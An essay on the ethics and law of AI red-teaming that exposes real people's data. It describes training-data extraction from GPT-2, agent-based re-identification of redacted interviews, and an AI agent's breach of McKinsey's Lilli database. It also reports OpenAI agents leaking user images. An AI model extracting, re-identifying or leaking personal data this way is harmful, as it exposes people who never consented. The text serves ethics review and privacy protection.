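# Ethical Review of AI Red-Teaming That Exposes Real People's Personal Information

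## What these studies do and whose information they bring out

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it do what it should not. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or a coding agent to delete files that its user told it to leave alone. Most of these tests put no outsider at risk while they run, but some succeed only if the system reveals a real person's name, address, phone number or hidden identity. That person, called the affected person here, is usually not the tester, the developer or a user, and never agreed to take part.

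*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) has most of the features that make such work hard to judge. The study tested whether GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released publicly in 2019, would reproduce passages of its training text word for word. The prevailing view was that it would not, because GPT-2 did almost as well on new text as on the 40 gigabytes of web pages in its training set. Researchers took such a small gap as a sign that a model had not memorized individual documents.

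"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 passages of about 200 words each. It ranked them by statistical signs of memorization, such as GPT-2 assigning a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model would. It then selected 1,800 passages from near the top of the rankings and checked each with a manual web search. OpenAI staff compared all 1,800 with the original training data and found that 604 contained verbatim training text. On average, GPT-2 predicted its training text only slightly better than unseen text, but that average hid a minority of documents that the model reproduced almost perfectly.

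Much of the extracted text was harmless, such as news headlines, software licenses and error logs. But 46 passages named individuals outside news stories, and 32 held contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a man's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number, all of them accurate. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account by four of the same authors, calls him Peter W. and notes that his details appeared on only six web pages, all professional.

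Carlini and colleagues defined a formal measure of this kind of rarity. A string *s* is "*k*-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* documents of the training set *X*, that is, |{*x* ∈ *X* : *s* ⊆ *x*}| ≤ *k*. The lower the *k*, the more the memorized text resembles private information rather than common knowledge. The extracted usernames of six people, all from a single chat log, had *k* = 1. The measure ignores repetition within a document, though, and such repetition mattered a good deal. In one experiment, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every web link that occurred at least 33 times within a single document. A phone number in the footer of every message in one long archived thread could plausibly be repeated that often.

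The researchers took several steps to limit harm, and later studies can be measured against them. They chose a public model trained on the public web, so that anything they extracted could already be found there. They extracted data indiscriminately rather than targeting particular people. They masked personal details in the paper and told OpenAI what they had found. They also got permission from the man whose partly masked details appear in the opening figure.

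These measures were careful for their time but had gaps. The researchers conceded that masking protects people only partly, since anyone who learns of the weakness can repeat the attack, and they also released their code. The permission covered printing the example but could not cover the extraction, which had already happened. It is also unclear how many people the researchers asked. In Google's announcement of the work, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Carlini (2020) wrote that the team had followed up with "individuals" whose information it extracted. The paper mentions one person, out of at least 16 private individuals whose contact details were extracted. The paper is more specific and probably more reliable.

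GPT-2 is an old model, but researchers have since extracted training data from far larger commercial ones, including ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examines whether entire books can be extracted.

### Four ways a test can reach a real person

Peter W.'s case is an example of **extraction**, which means getting a model to output text it memorized from its training data. A tester who claims extraction has to show that the text came from the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat almost anything on request, including text it never saw in training. It proposes running the same procedure on comparable text from outside the training set and comparing the results. Carlini and colleagues knew of the crudest form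 of this problem and gave GPT-2 only short openings to continue. The problem matters to ethics reviewers too, because a study that feeds real addresses into a model and gets them back has handled people's data and may show nothing about memorization.

**Inference** is getting a model to work out facts about a person that no single text states. Suppose a woman posts for years on a gardening forum under a nickname. In one thread she complains about a tram line, in another about night shifts on her ward. She never gives her city or her job, but a model that reads all her posts can make a good guess at both. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) treat this ability as well established. They add that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, but a model can do so at lower cost. The woman couldn't protect herself by deleting any one sentence,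 and a wrong guess can hurt her as much as a right one.

**Re-identification** links an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person. For example, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent redacted interviews with scientists and judged that it had correctly named nine of the scientists.

Lastly, an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, may **reach live records**. In early 2026 a security start-up called Codewall ran such an agent against Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent could read and change a working database that held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. Codewall also told The Stack, and wrote on its own blog, that the agent had read individual employees' search histories.

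The extent of the exposure there is disputed. McKinsey confirmed the flaw but said that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence of access to client data. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst cited by The Decoder, thinks the flaw was probably serious but that Codewall overstated what it had demonstrated, blurring the difference between being able to read records and taking them. McKinsey's assurance is about client data, but the search histories belonged to its staff. These were current records that the staff had every reason to think private, whereas Peter W.'s details were years old and on the open web.

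### Who is involved, and who can fix anything

These studies involve four parties besides the affected person. The tester runs the study, the developer builds the AI system, and the data holder controls the dataset or system the information came from. The fourth party is the public, which benefits from knowing that a weakness exists but also includes the people who might exploit it.

One organization often fills several of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and data holder in the GPT-2 study, and two of the testers worked there. McKinsey ran Lilli and held the records behind it. Anthropic had published the interviews that Lermen and colleagues used, and one of the paper's co-authors works there. Affected people tend to have no other role, and therefore no part in discussions about the test.

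Ordinary security testing is simpler. A tester finds a flaw in a company's system and reports it to the company, which has the motive and the means to fix it. Customers whose records the flaw could expose are safer afterwards, even if they never hear about it. The Lilli case followed this course as far as the flaw itself was concerned, which McKinsey said it had fixed within hours.

Peter W. had no such remedy, because GPT-2 would still have contained his details even if he had taken them off all six pages. Carlini and colleagues found passages in the model that had since disappeared from the web pages they came from, and warned that language models may unintentionally archive deleted material. OpenAI could train later models differently, but it could not recall the copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded. Deleting information from a trained model is also unreliable. *Cross-Lingual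 Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), a study of whether personal details memorized from English text can be extracted in four other European languages, cites earlier work on "unlearning" in which a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese.

Someone who tests a website's login can often prove a flaw with a dummy account, but an extraction study of this kind proves it by recovering a real person's data. Researchers can instead plant an invented credit card number in the training text and see whether the model reproduces it, as Carlini had done in earlier research. This exposes nobody, but it requires control over the training, and Carlini and colleagues objected that planted strings may not behave like text that people actually write. They wanted to know what a model had memorized from ordinary training text, so they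 needed real documents that contained information about real people.

Affected people also tend not to find out that their information was exposed. The GPT-2 paper reports only one contact with an affected person. If that count is complete, most of the people in its results presumably never found out. In the statements The Stack printed, neither Codewall's founder nor McKinsey mentioned telling the employees whose searches the agent had read.

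Sometimes nobody can notify the people whose information was exposed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, in an accident rather than a test. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents had apparently found the images in the company's own training data. OpenAI removes account details before it trains on user data, and says it therefore cannot link the images back to accounts, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. The company would not say whether the images showed real people. Removing account details was meant to protect users, but it left OpenAI unable to identify whom to notify. A red-team study that discards names as it goes can have the same problem.

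### Why "it was already public" settles less than it seems to

The main defense of the GPT-2 study is that it revealed no secrets, since anyone with a search engine could have found Peter W.'s phone number. This defense is complete if privacy means secrecy.

Carlini and colleagues also applied a broader view of privacy, contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is breached when information leaves the setting it was shared for, even if it was never secret. Peter W. had posted his details online so that people could contact him about a software project. GPT-2 produced the same details with no connection to the project. Wallace and colleagues imagine a customer-service chatbot, built on such a model, that gives his number to a stranger who asked about something else. They contrast this with a search engine, which also copies personal data from the web but shows it in a setting people understand,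 as a list of results with sources.

Two of their other examples are worse. In one, GPT-2 generated a fictional chat about transgender rights between two real users. Their usernames appeared in only two places on the web, both private chat logs leaked during the GamerGate harassment campaign. The logs were "public" in that a crawler could reach them, but it would be odd to treat the leak as the users' consent to anything. In the other, GPT-2 generated a news story about a real murder that named as the killer a person who had been the victim of an unrelated murder. The names were already public, but the false accusation was new.

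Contextual integrity applies to the tester as well. The team that tested GPT-2 checked its 1,800 candidates by searching the web for the text and sending all of it to OpenAI. The researchers therefore handled personal details that people had posted for other purposes. The extra exposure was slight because OpenAI already held the data and the team masked the details it published. It would not be slight with the chat logs of a hospital or a law firm. A weakness of the framework is that people can disagree about what the original setting allowed. Someone who posts a work number on a professional page has accepted calls from some strangers, but deciding which ones takes judgment.

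### The rules that already exist

Nobody designed a set of rules for these tests in particular. They fall under three older ones, each with a different party in mind.

Data-protection law governs what organizations may do with information about identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires them to collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to keep it appropriately secure. Wallace and colleagues, who are computer scientists, not lawyers, argued that a model that memorizes personal data probably fails the security requirement. They also said the law is unclear on whether people can demand that their data be removed from a model after training.

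Coordinated disclosure is a practice from computer security in which a tester privately reports a flaw to whoever can fix it, then publishes after an agreed or announced delay, called an embargo. Codewall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his company's blog post before the two sides settled on a publication date. He also regarded McKinsey's published disclosure policy as permission to test. Kiledjian questions whether such a policy covers systematically reading a database of real users' records.

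An ethics board reviews research before it starts, and it is the only one of the three arrangements whose main concern is the person being studied. In the United States, it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The law gives it authority only over research on "human subjects", and a study of a model's output may or may not meet the legal definition of that term. The GPT-2 paper has an ethics section but does not mention a board.

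## Deciding whether a study counts as human-subjects research

A US ethics board's authority over a study depends on the Common Rule, a regulation on human-subjects research that many federal agencies share. It is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its current version took effect in July 2018. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), and the official text of the key terms is in the Code's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020).

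A study falls into one of three categories. If it is not human-subjects research, the board has no authority over it. If it is human-subjects research but exempt, the team can usually skip a full review as long as it meets the conditions of the exemption. Otherwise, the board must review the study and can require changes or reject it. Researchers often use "exempt" for both of the first two categories, but an exempt study can lose that status partway through if the team breaks one of the conditions.

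### Is it research, and is there a living person?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the definition expressly includes testing and evaluation. Red-teaming meant for publication will nearly always qualify. A test that a company runs only to fix its own chatbot may not, because its purpose is to learn about one product. An internal test that unexpectedly produces publishable results is harder to classify. Since the definition depends on what the investigation was designed to do, a team that might publish should go to the institutional review board before it starts.

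The definition of human-subjects research excludes journalism, biography and history when the work focuses directly on the individuals it collects information about. A reporter who gets a chatbot to reveal a senator's home address, and writes about the senator, does not need approval from a review board. An extraction study does not qualify for this exclusion because it collects names only as evidence for a general claim about models.

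A human subject must also be a living individual. Extracted text rarely shows whether the people it names are still alive, so a team with dozens of names should assume that most of those people are.

A living person becomes a human subject in one of two ways. The first is through intervention or interaction, as when University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to see whether they changed users' minds. A tester who only queries a model does not intervene or interact with anyone. The second is when the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about the person. This applies even when the model is the object of study, as long as the information is about a person and is both private and identifiable.

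### Was the information ever private?

Under the Common Rule, information is private if it is about behavior that a person can reasonably expect nobody is observing or recording, or if a person provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, as with a medical record.

Peter W.'s phone number fits neither description, because he posted it so that people could call him. But the two users in the leaked GamerGate chat logs were writing to each other and had no reason to expect an audience, so their messages were private when they wrote them.

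The most detailed federal advice on such questions comes from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS. Its recommendations are not law, and its *Considerations and Recommendations Concerning Internet Research* (2013) predates the current definitions. SACHRP started from the presumption that information people intentionally post online is public, unless the law or the site's privacy policy or terms of service indicate otherwise. It also discussed a cruder test based on membership, under which a forum is private if someone has to approve new members and public if anyone can join, even with a password.

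SACHRP pointed out that a person's expectation of privacy has to be reasonable, not just sincere, and that anything archived online has by definition been recorded. But it was concerned that someone who wrongly thought a post would stay among friends may be just as embarrassed or harmed when it spreads. It therefore raised the possibility that boards should review some studies that the regulation exempts, depending on how sensitive the data is, and left that choice to researchers and institutions.

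Testers of commercial models often don't know what the models were trained on, so they learn whether they have obtained private information only when the output appears, after the board has ruled. Section 46.119 of the Common Rule covers studies that begin with no intention of involving human subjects, and it requires review before any subjects are involved. That is little help when the first sign of a subject is a private message in the model's output. A sensible protocol describes the worst output the team could plausibly get, so that the board can rule on it.

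### Is the person identifiable?

Research using private information counts as human-subjects research only if the investigator knows whose information it is, or if the person's identity "may readily be ascertained". A phone number listed beside a name meets this test, but redacted interviews and pseudonymous posts are less clear, and SACHRP noted that neither regulation nor guidance defined "readily". It doubted that counting the clicks needed to reach a name would work. It also noted that if the investigator's skill matters, studying the same dataset could be human-subjects research for one investigator and not for another.

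AI agents have narrowed that gap in skill. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of 125 interviews in which scientists described their use of AI to the company's interviewing tool. Li had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for the publications. The agent found the right publication for six interviews. In some cases this was a single-author thesis, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, and consumer chatbots with web search did similarly well.

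If identifying someone in four minutes for half a dollar counts as doing so "readily", then many datasets that researchers share as de-identified contain identifiable information about at least a few people. Nobody can tell which people are identifiable without trying to identify them. Li adds that the number of identifiable people can grow after a dataset is released, as scientists publish papers they had described as work in progress. A board that reviews a dataset only once, when researchers apply, may therefore reach a conclusion that soon becomes outdated.

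The Common Rule partly provides for this by requiring federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, in consultation with experts in re-identification. The agencies must also assess which analytic techniques produce such information and publish a list of them. Adding AI agents with web search to that list would spare review boards much guesswork.

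### Does a model "generate" private information?

The word "generates" is fairly new. Under the older definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person became a subject only if the investigator "obtains" data or information about them. Federal officials took "obtains" to include using, studying or analyzing information that the investigator already held, according to *FAQs from Applicants*, a guide from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 2018 text wrote that reading into law and went further by adding "generates".

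The revised Common Rule added "generates" to its definition of a human subject, but this changes little for extraction because the definition already included "obtains." A team that gets a model to output someone's address has obtained the address, however the model produced it.

Re-identification is the clearest case of generating identifiable private information. The team starts with an interview that has no name attached and creates a new record of a named scientist admitting to weak technical skills or complaining about a colleague. The duty to list techniques supports this reading because it rests on the idea that analysis can create identifiable private information.

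It is less clear whether inferred facts count as private information. Suppose a model infers from a woman's gardening posts that she is a nurse in a particular city. She never provided that fact to anyone, and it isn't quite a record of behavior she thought unobserved, so neither half of the definition of "private information" fits well. A board could conclude that the rule doesn't cover it. But the regulation only says what private information "includes", which leaves room for other kinds, and it would be strange if a fact lost protection because the person had been careful never to state it. False output is also hard to classify. GPT-2, for example, attributed a murder to a man who was actually a murder victim. The rule did not cover him because he was dead. The definition does not require information to be true, but a false accusation against a living person could be private information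 only on a generous reading, even though it may do more harm than a correct phone number.

### The two exemptions that matter

If a study involves human subjects, the exemption most likely to apply is the fourth in section 46.104(d), which covers "secondary research". HHS, quoting the preamble to the revised rule, describes this as reusing identifiable information collected for another "primary" or "initial" activity. A study can qualify on any one of four grounds, two of which are relevant to most red-teaming.

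**Publicly available information, (d)(4)(i).** The only condition is that the identifiable private information is publicly available. A leaked chat log is both private and available. SACHRP, citing WikiLeaks as an example of a leak, told boards to check that data presented as public really is available without restrictions that would limit the proposed use. On that advice, a leaked log doesn't count as publicly available just because a web crawler can reach it.

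This ground probably does not cover re-identification. The transcript and the scientist's thesis are public, but the link between them is not, and a team can hardly be said to "reuse" a link it created itself. Another ground of the same exemption, (d)(4)(iv), mentions research that generates identifiable information, so the drafters did consider exempting such research. That ground covers only research by or for federal agencies using government data, and it imposes security and privacy conditions. The ground for public information contains nothing similar.

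On the other side, SACHRP stated that research with publicly available datasets, "with or without identifiers", needs no review. Many boards would probably treat that as settling the question, but some universities have added a warning. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County keeps a list of pre-approved sources of public data, yet its *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* asks researchers to contact the compliance office if merging public datasets may make people easier to identify. An agent with web search combines public data in a similar way every time it runs.

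**Information recorded without identifiers, (d)(4)(ii).** This exemption applies only if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, does not contact the subjects and does not re-identify them. The last two conditions are recent. *Frequently Asked Questions From Applicants*, an NIH guide archived in 2008, quotes the older exemption, which required only that the sources be public or that the records not identify anyone.

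The ban on re-identifying people rules out this exemption for any study whose purpose is re-identification. The ban on contact can cause problems for other studies. Suppose a team tests a model that has memorized private messages, masking every name, and finds that the model readily reveals a woman's current address and why she moved. If the team writes to warn her, it no longer meets the conditions of the exemption. The drafters presumably wanted to protect people from uninvited contact by researchers, but here the ban penalizes the team for a considerate act.

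A team that expects to notify people can still rely on the exemption's ground for public information, which does not ban contact, if the information is in fact public. Or it can skip the exemption and apply for review with a waiver of consent. As SACHRP summarizes the conditions for a waiver, the study must pose no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and subjects should get "additional pertinent information after participation" when appropriate. Review with a waiver therefore allows the team to tell people afterwards, and may require it. This route takes more paperwork than the exemption, but the paperwork may be modest. For minimal-risk studies of certain listed types, one experienced board member can approve the application, though only the full board can reject it.

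### Three studies put through the questions

**Extraction from a model trained on public web text.** The GPT-2 study was research, and it obtained identifiable information about people who were probably alive. The contact details from professional pages weren't private, so they didn't make it human-subjects research. For the leaked chat logs, the next question is whether the exemption for public information applies, and the leak makes that doubtful. A board would most likely have called the study exempt or outside its authority, and it would have been right about most of the material. The same protocol should get a different answer if the model was trained on users' conversations, even if the tester used identical prompts.

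**Re-identification of published interviews.** Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with scientists, creative professionals and members of the general workforce, and at least four studies in 2026 tried to identify the people in them. Li found six matches, and Lermen and colleagues reported nine. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) then applied Li's method to the full set and found 53 re-identifiable transcripts, including those where the search ended at a small group such as a paper's authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) verified 43 matches.

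What the participants could reasonably expect is in dispute. The interviewing tool told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li raised the matter, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent to publication of the words is good evidence that the words were no longer private. It is much weaker evidence about the names, at least for people who had just heard that nobody would attribute anything to them. (Li quotes that assurance from the workforce interviews, and her own matches were all scientists, who may have heard something different.)

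Ethics boards' rulings vary less than the arguments. ETH Zurich's board approved Lermen and colleagues' study. Northeastern University's board approved Wen and Li's study "as an exempt protocol", though their ethics statement does not give the exemption category. It can't have been the category for information recorded without identifiers, because that one bans re-identification. Li's earlier paper, from the same university, discusses ethics at some length but doesn't mention a board.

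"Approved" may also refer to the use of recruited raters rather than to the people whose information was exposed. Wen and Li had 30 people judge whether interviews were real or synthetic, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* recruited 102 participants for one study and 92 for another. Such raters are ordinary human subjects, and review boards are used to them. If an ethics statement reports approval without saying whom it covered, readers learn little from it about the people whose names were exposed.

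*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) evaluated a tool that replaces personal details in a user's question before it reaches a chatbot. The 1,124 test questions contained only made-up names, numbers and addresses. Jathanna stated that this was not human-subjects research and that "No IRB review was sought or required". No board ruled on this, but Jathanna's judgment is correct on the text of the rule because the study involved no living individual.

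Synthetic data can still describe real people. A model wrote the 822 interviews in *AgentDoxx*, but each is based on facts about a real person who had answered questions on a Reddit forum, and an attack on an interview succeeds when it names that person. The study therefore involves living individuals. The exemption for public information probably covers them, since they had voluntarily disclosed their identities and linked to their own web pages, but a board should get to consider whether it does.

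### What boards have ruled, and what followed

Four well-known disputes, all older than the studies of Anthropic's interviews, show how little a ruling can settle.

In 2008 sociologists at Harvard released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students, an entire class at a college they did not name. Harvard's ethics board had approved the project, and the college and Facebook had given permission. The researchers removed the names and made users of the data promise not to identify anyone. Within days the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer and others worked out that the college was Harvard, largely from the public codebook and the researchers' own descriptions. Knowing the college made students with unusual combinations of traits much easier to find, and the researchers later withdrew the data. Zimmer also noticed that student research assistants had collected the profiles from inside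 Harvard's Facebook network, so they may have seen pages that students had closed to outsiders. SACHRP's later advice treats a social-network profile as public if any user of the site can see it. Even under that fairly permissive test, profiles visible only within one college would not count as public.

Emil Kirkegaard, a student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his collaborators took no such care in 2016, when they collected data from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid and posted it online. The data included usernames, locations and answers to intimate questions. When asked whether he had tried to anonymize it, Kirkegaard replied that it was already public. Aarhus said he had not acted on its behalf, and there is no public record that any ethics board saw the project. The data came down after OkCupid made a copyright claim. The reliance on a law that protects the company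 suggests that the users had few options.

In the other two cases, boards ruled that the work did not involve human subjects. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its volunteer maintainers would catch them. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers had no prior approval and had not realized that they were enrolling people without consent. Peer reviewers advised them to contact their board, which decided that the work was not human-subjects research. In April 2021 a senior Linux maintainer barred contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

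Later that year, a Princeton-led team emailed websites to ask how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. The team sent the emails under invented identities and cited a legal deadline for replying. Some recipients who ran small personal sites took the email as a legal threat and paid for a lawyer's advice. Princeton's review board had determined in advance that the study did not involve human subjects. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologized, stopped it and promised to delete the responses.

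Both rulings are defensible because a subject is defined as someone "about whom" the investigator obtains information, and these teams wanted to know about a review process and companies' policies. But people spent hours, and in some cases money, on a test they had not agreed to. A board could use the same reasoning to dismiss an AI red-team study because it studies a model. That argument would be weaker, because researchers who extract a private address have obtained information about a person, whatever their purpose, while Minnesota's researchers did not need to learn anything personal about the maintainers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude from the Linux case that a board's determination alone may not be enough to base ethical decisions on in security research. The Princeton case is stronger evidence for their conclusion, since that team did ask its board first.

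### The argument over "already public"

Kirkegaard's defense was an extreme version of a position that many careful researchers hold. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, states that ethics boards commonly interpret research on public, pseudonymous data as exempt, particularly when the data isn't sensitive. A university board applied this interpretation even to the sensitive posts in *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), which examined what people write on social media about using chatbots for mental-health support. The case for this view is strong when a study only reads posts, because anyone can read them and one more reader adds almost no harm. Asking thousands of pseudonymous strangers for consent would also be impractical, and contacting them might itself be an intrusion.

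Zimmer and others reply that people's expectations matter more than whether a stranger could technically get access. A student who shares a profile with her college has not agreed to appear in a dataset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* takes up the familiar comparison with a public park, where researchers may watch whoever walks by, and says that online "the concepts of public and private are much more complex". SACHRP observed that eavesdropping is rude even in a park, which is close to the idea of contextual integrity.

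Each side can find support in the Common Rule, which defines private information by what a person can reasonably expect but bases the exemption on whether the information is publicly available. The exemption is applied after the definition, so availability decides the outcome whenever the two conflict. People who think expectations should matter more are therefore mostly arguing about ethics or about changing the law, and a board that agrees with them has to go beyond the regulation, as SACHRP said it might.

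The precautions researchers take with public posts suggest that many of them don't consider every use of those posts acceptable. The Reddit study paraphrased every quotation so that nobody could trace it with a search engine, and the mental-health study removed usernames and metadata.

The reply is the stronger argument for most AI red-teaming, because the tests involve more than reading. A system that reads ten years of a woman's posts and returns her name is different from a harmless extra reader browsing a forum, because her name was not available to anyone in any useful sense until the test produced it.

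Sending more studies to full review would fix only part of this, because the regulation limits what a board may weigh. A board considers the risks that the research itself poses to its subjects, but under section 46.111(a)(2) it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". That restriction arguably covers the danger that someone will copy a published attack and use it on other people. Li left out her prompts and operational details because of that danger, and she may have had to make that judgment without help from a board.

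### Who falls outside the rule

These questions arise only if the Common Rule applies. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Universities generally require review of other human-subjects research under their own policies, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who add that researchers outside the United States may have no comparable review board or may be free to decide whether to use one.

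Company laboratories are the largest group outside the rule. It does not cover a developer that red-teams its own model with its own money, a security start-up, or an independent researcher. If a company takes a federal grant for a human-subjects study, the rule covers that study, because the definition of "institution" includes private entities. A university co-author can bring a mixed team under the university's policy, but not reliably. The GPT-2 paper had both academic and company authors and mentions no review board.

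*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) is a useful example because it is candid about its ethical limitations. It reports an internal evaluation of conversations on a commercial platform, some of them with elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. The paper lists the lack of board review as a limitation, suggests that the study might have qualified for an exemption anyway, and acknowledges that accepting a platform's terms of service is not informed consent to appear in published research. A company with no obligation to disclose these points could have omitted them.

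The coverage is therefore nearly the opposite of what the risks would suggest. A university team that studies public forum posts will probably have to fill in a form. Codewall's agent read McKinsey employees' search histories, which are private under any definition in this field, but the Common Rule gave no ethics board authority to review that work.

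## Checking data-protection law and permission to test

The GDPR has no counterpart to the American exemption for publicly available information. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so public information counts too. Peter W.'s phone number was personal data on his web pages, in GPT-2's output and in the testers' notes. The GDPR also applies to almost anyone who handles such data, whether or not they call it research, so within its territory it covers the company laboratories, start-ups and independent researchers that the Common Rule misses.

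European law also settles some cases that the American definition leaves in doubt. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data extracted from a model may be accurate or inaccurate, because models infer statistically. Personal data therefore includes a correct guess that a forum user is a nurse, as well as a false accusation of murder against a living man.

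Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and is responsible for it. When a tester chooses to extract people's details and decides what to do with that information, the tester's university or company normally becomes a controller. Two institutions that design a study together may be joint controllers. A contractor who tests a model strictly on the developer's instructions may only be the developer's "processor", which has fewer duties. The EDPB wants the parties to agree on their roles before the processing begins.

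### What a team must settle before it starts

Consent won't work as a legal basis, because nobody knows in advance whose details the model will produce. A public university can often rely on its public task of doing research, if national law provides for that. Most other organisations will rely on "legitimate interest", for which the EDPB sets out three conditions.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding out whether a widely used chatbot gives out home addresses should pass easily, since the EDPB's examples include better threat detection. The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would do. This is harder to show, because the team has to explain why it can't use invented people and why it needs 1,800 passages rather than 200. Finally, the interests of the affected people must not outweigh the team's interest. This depends partly on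 what those people could reasonably expect, given which site the data came from, what privacy settings it offered and whether they know the data is online. Public availability is one factor in this balance. The two users in the leaked GamerGate chat logs would have a strong claim, and Peter W. a weaker one.

A team can tip the balance with protective measures that go beyond what the GDPR requires. Storing the results securely, for example, carries little weight because the GDPR already requires it.

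**Sensitive data.** Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice reads this narrowly and looks for a clear, deliberate act by the person to make the data available to the general public. Writing about one's own diagnosis on an open page under one's own name may qualify, but having one's private messages leaked does not.

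The court has also ruled that if a controller collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate the items when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The EDPB repeats this ruling in its opinion. This is a problem for extraction studies. The GPT-2 team, for example, generated all its passages before looking closely at any of them, and a set that large will almost certainly contain details of someone's illness or politics. Inference studies have a similar problem, since the court held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation is also sensitive. In practice, most such studies need the exception for scientific research, which depends on EU or national law and so differs between countries.

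Article 89 of the GDPR sets the safeguards that researchers must adopt in return for some looser rules elsewhere in the regulation, such as permission to reuse data collected for another purpose and to keep it for longer. It does not supply a legal basis for processing personal data. If a team can reach its goal without identifying anyone, it has to work that way. For example, a study of how often a model prints phone numbers could count them by their pattern and discard the digits. A re-identification study can't do this because it tests whether people can be identified.

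In April 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on personal data in scientific research. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, they address when researchers may limit people's rights to erasure and objection, and how several organizations should divide their responsibilities. The safeguards they list include secure processing environments and confidentiality agreements, both of which suit a red-team study.

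**Telling people.** Under Article 14, a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must inform that person, usually within a month. The controller is exempt if informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, or would seriously impair the study's aims. It must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them. The EDPB says developers who scrape the web may use the exemption only when they fully meet its conditions, and testers should expect to be held to the same standard.

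A team that has extracted the contact details of 16 private individuals would have difficulty arguing that contacting them takes too much effort. The argument is stronger if the team has thousands of names without contact details. A team working in both the US and Europe may also find that the GDPR requires it to contact these people, while the American exemption for information recorded without identifiers forbids contact. If so, the team should probably give up the exemption.

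Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and always for large-scale processing of sensitive data. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, vulnerable people, combined datasets and new technology. A project with two of them usually needs an assessment. Extracting data from a commercial model whose training data is unknown will often require one, and re-identifying people with an AI agent nearly always will. The controller writes the assessment itself and needs no outside approval unless the remaining risk is high, in which case it must consult the regulator. An ethics board should ask to see the assessment, since it covers much of what the board wants to know.

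### Why regulators want tests that expose personal data

European regulators disagreed on whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data, and Ireland's regulator put the question to the EDPB in 2024. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued in July of that year that a large language model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words, not personal data. If that were right, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself when developers shared or ran it, though it might still apply to the model's inputs and outputs.

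The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data may be anonymous but that regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about people directly from it must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology.

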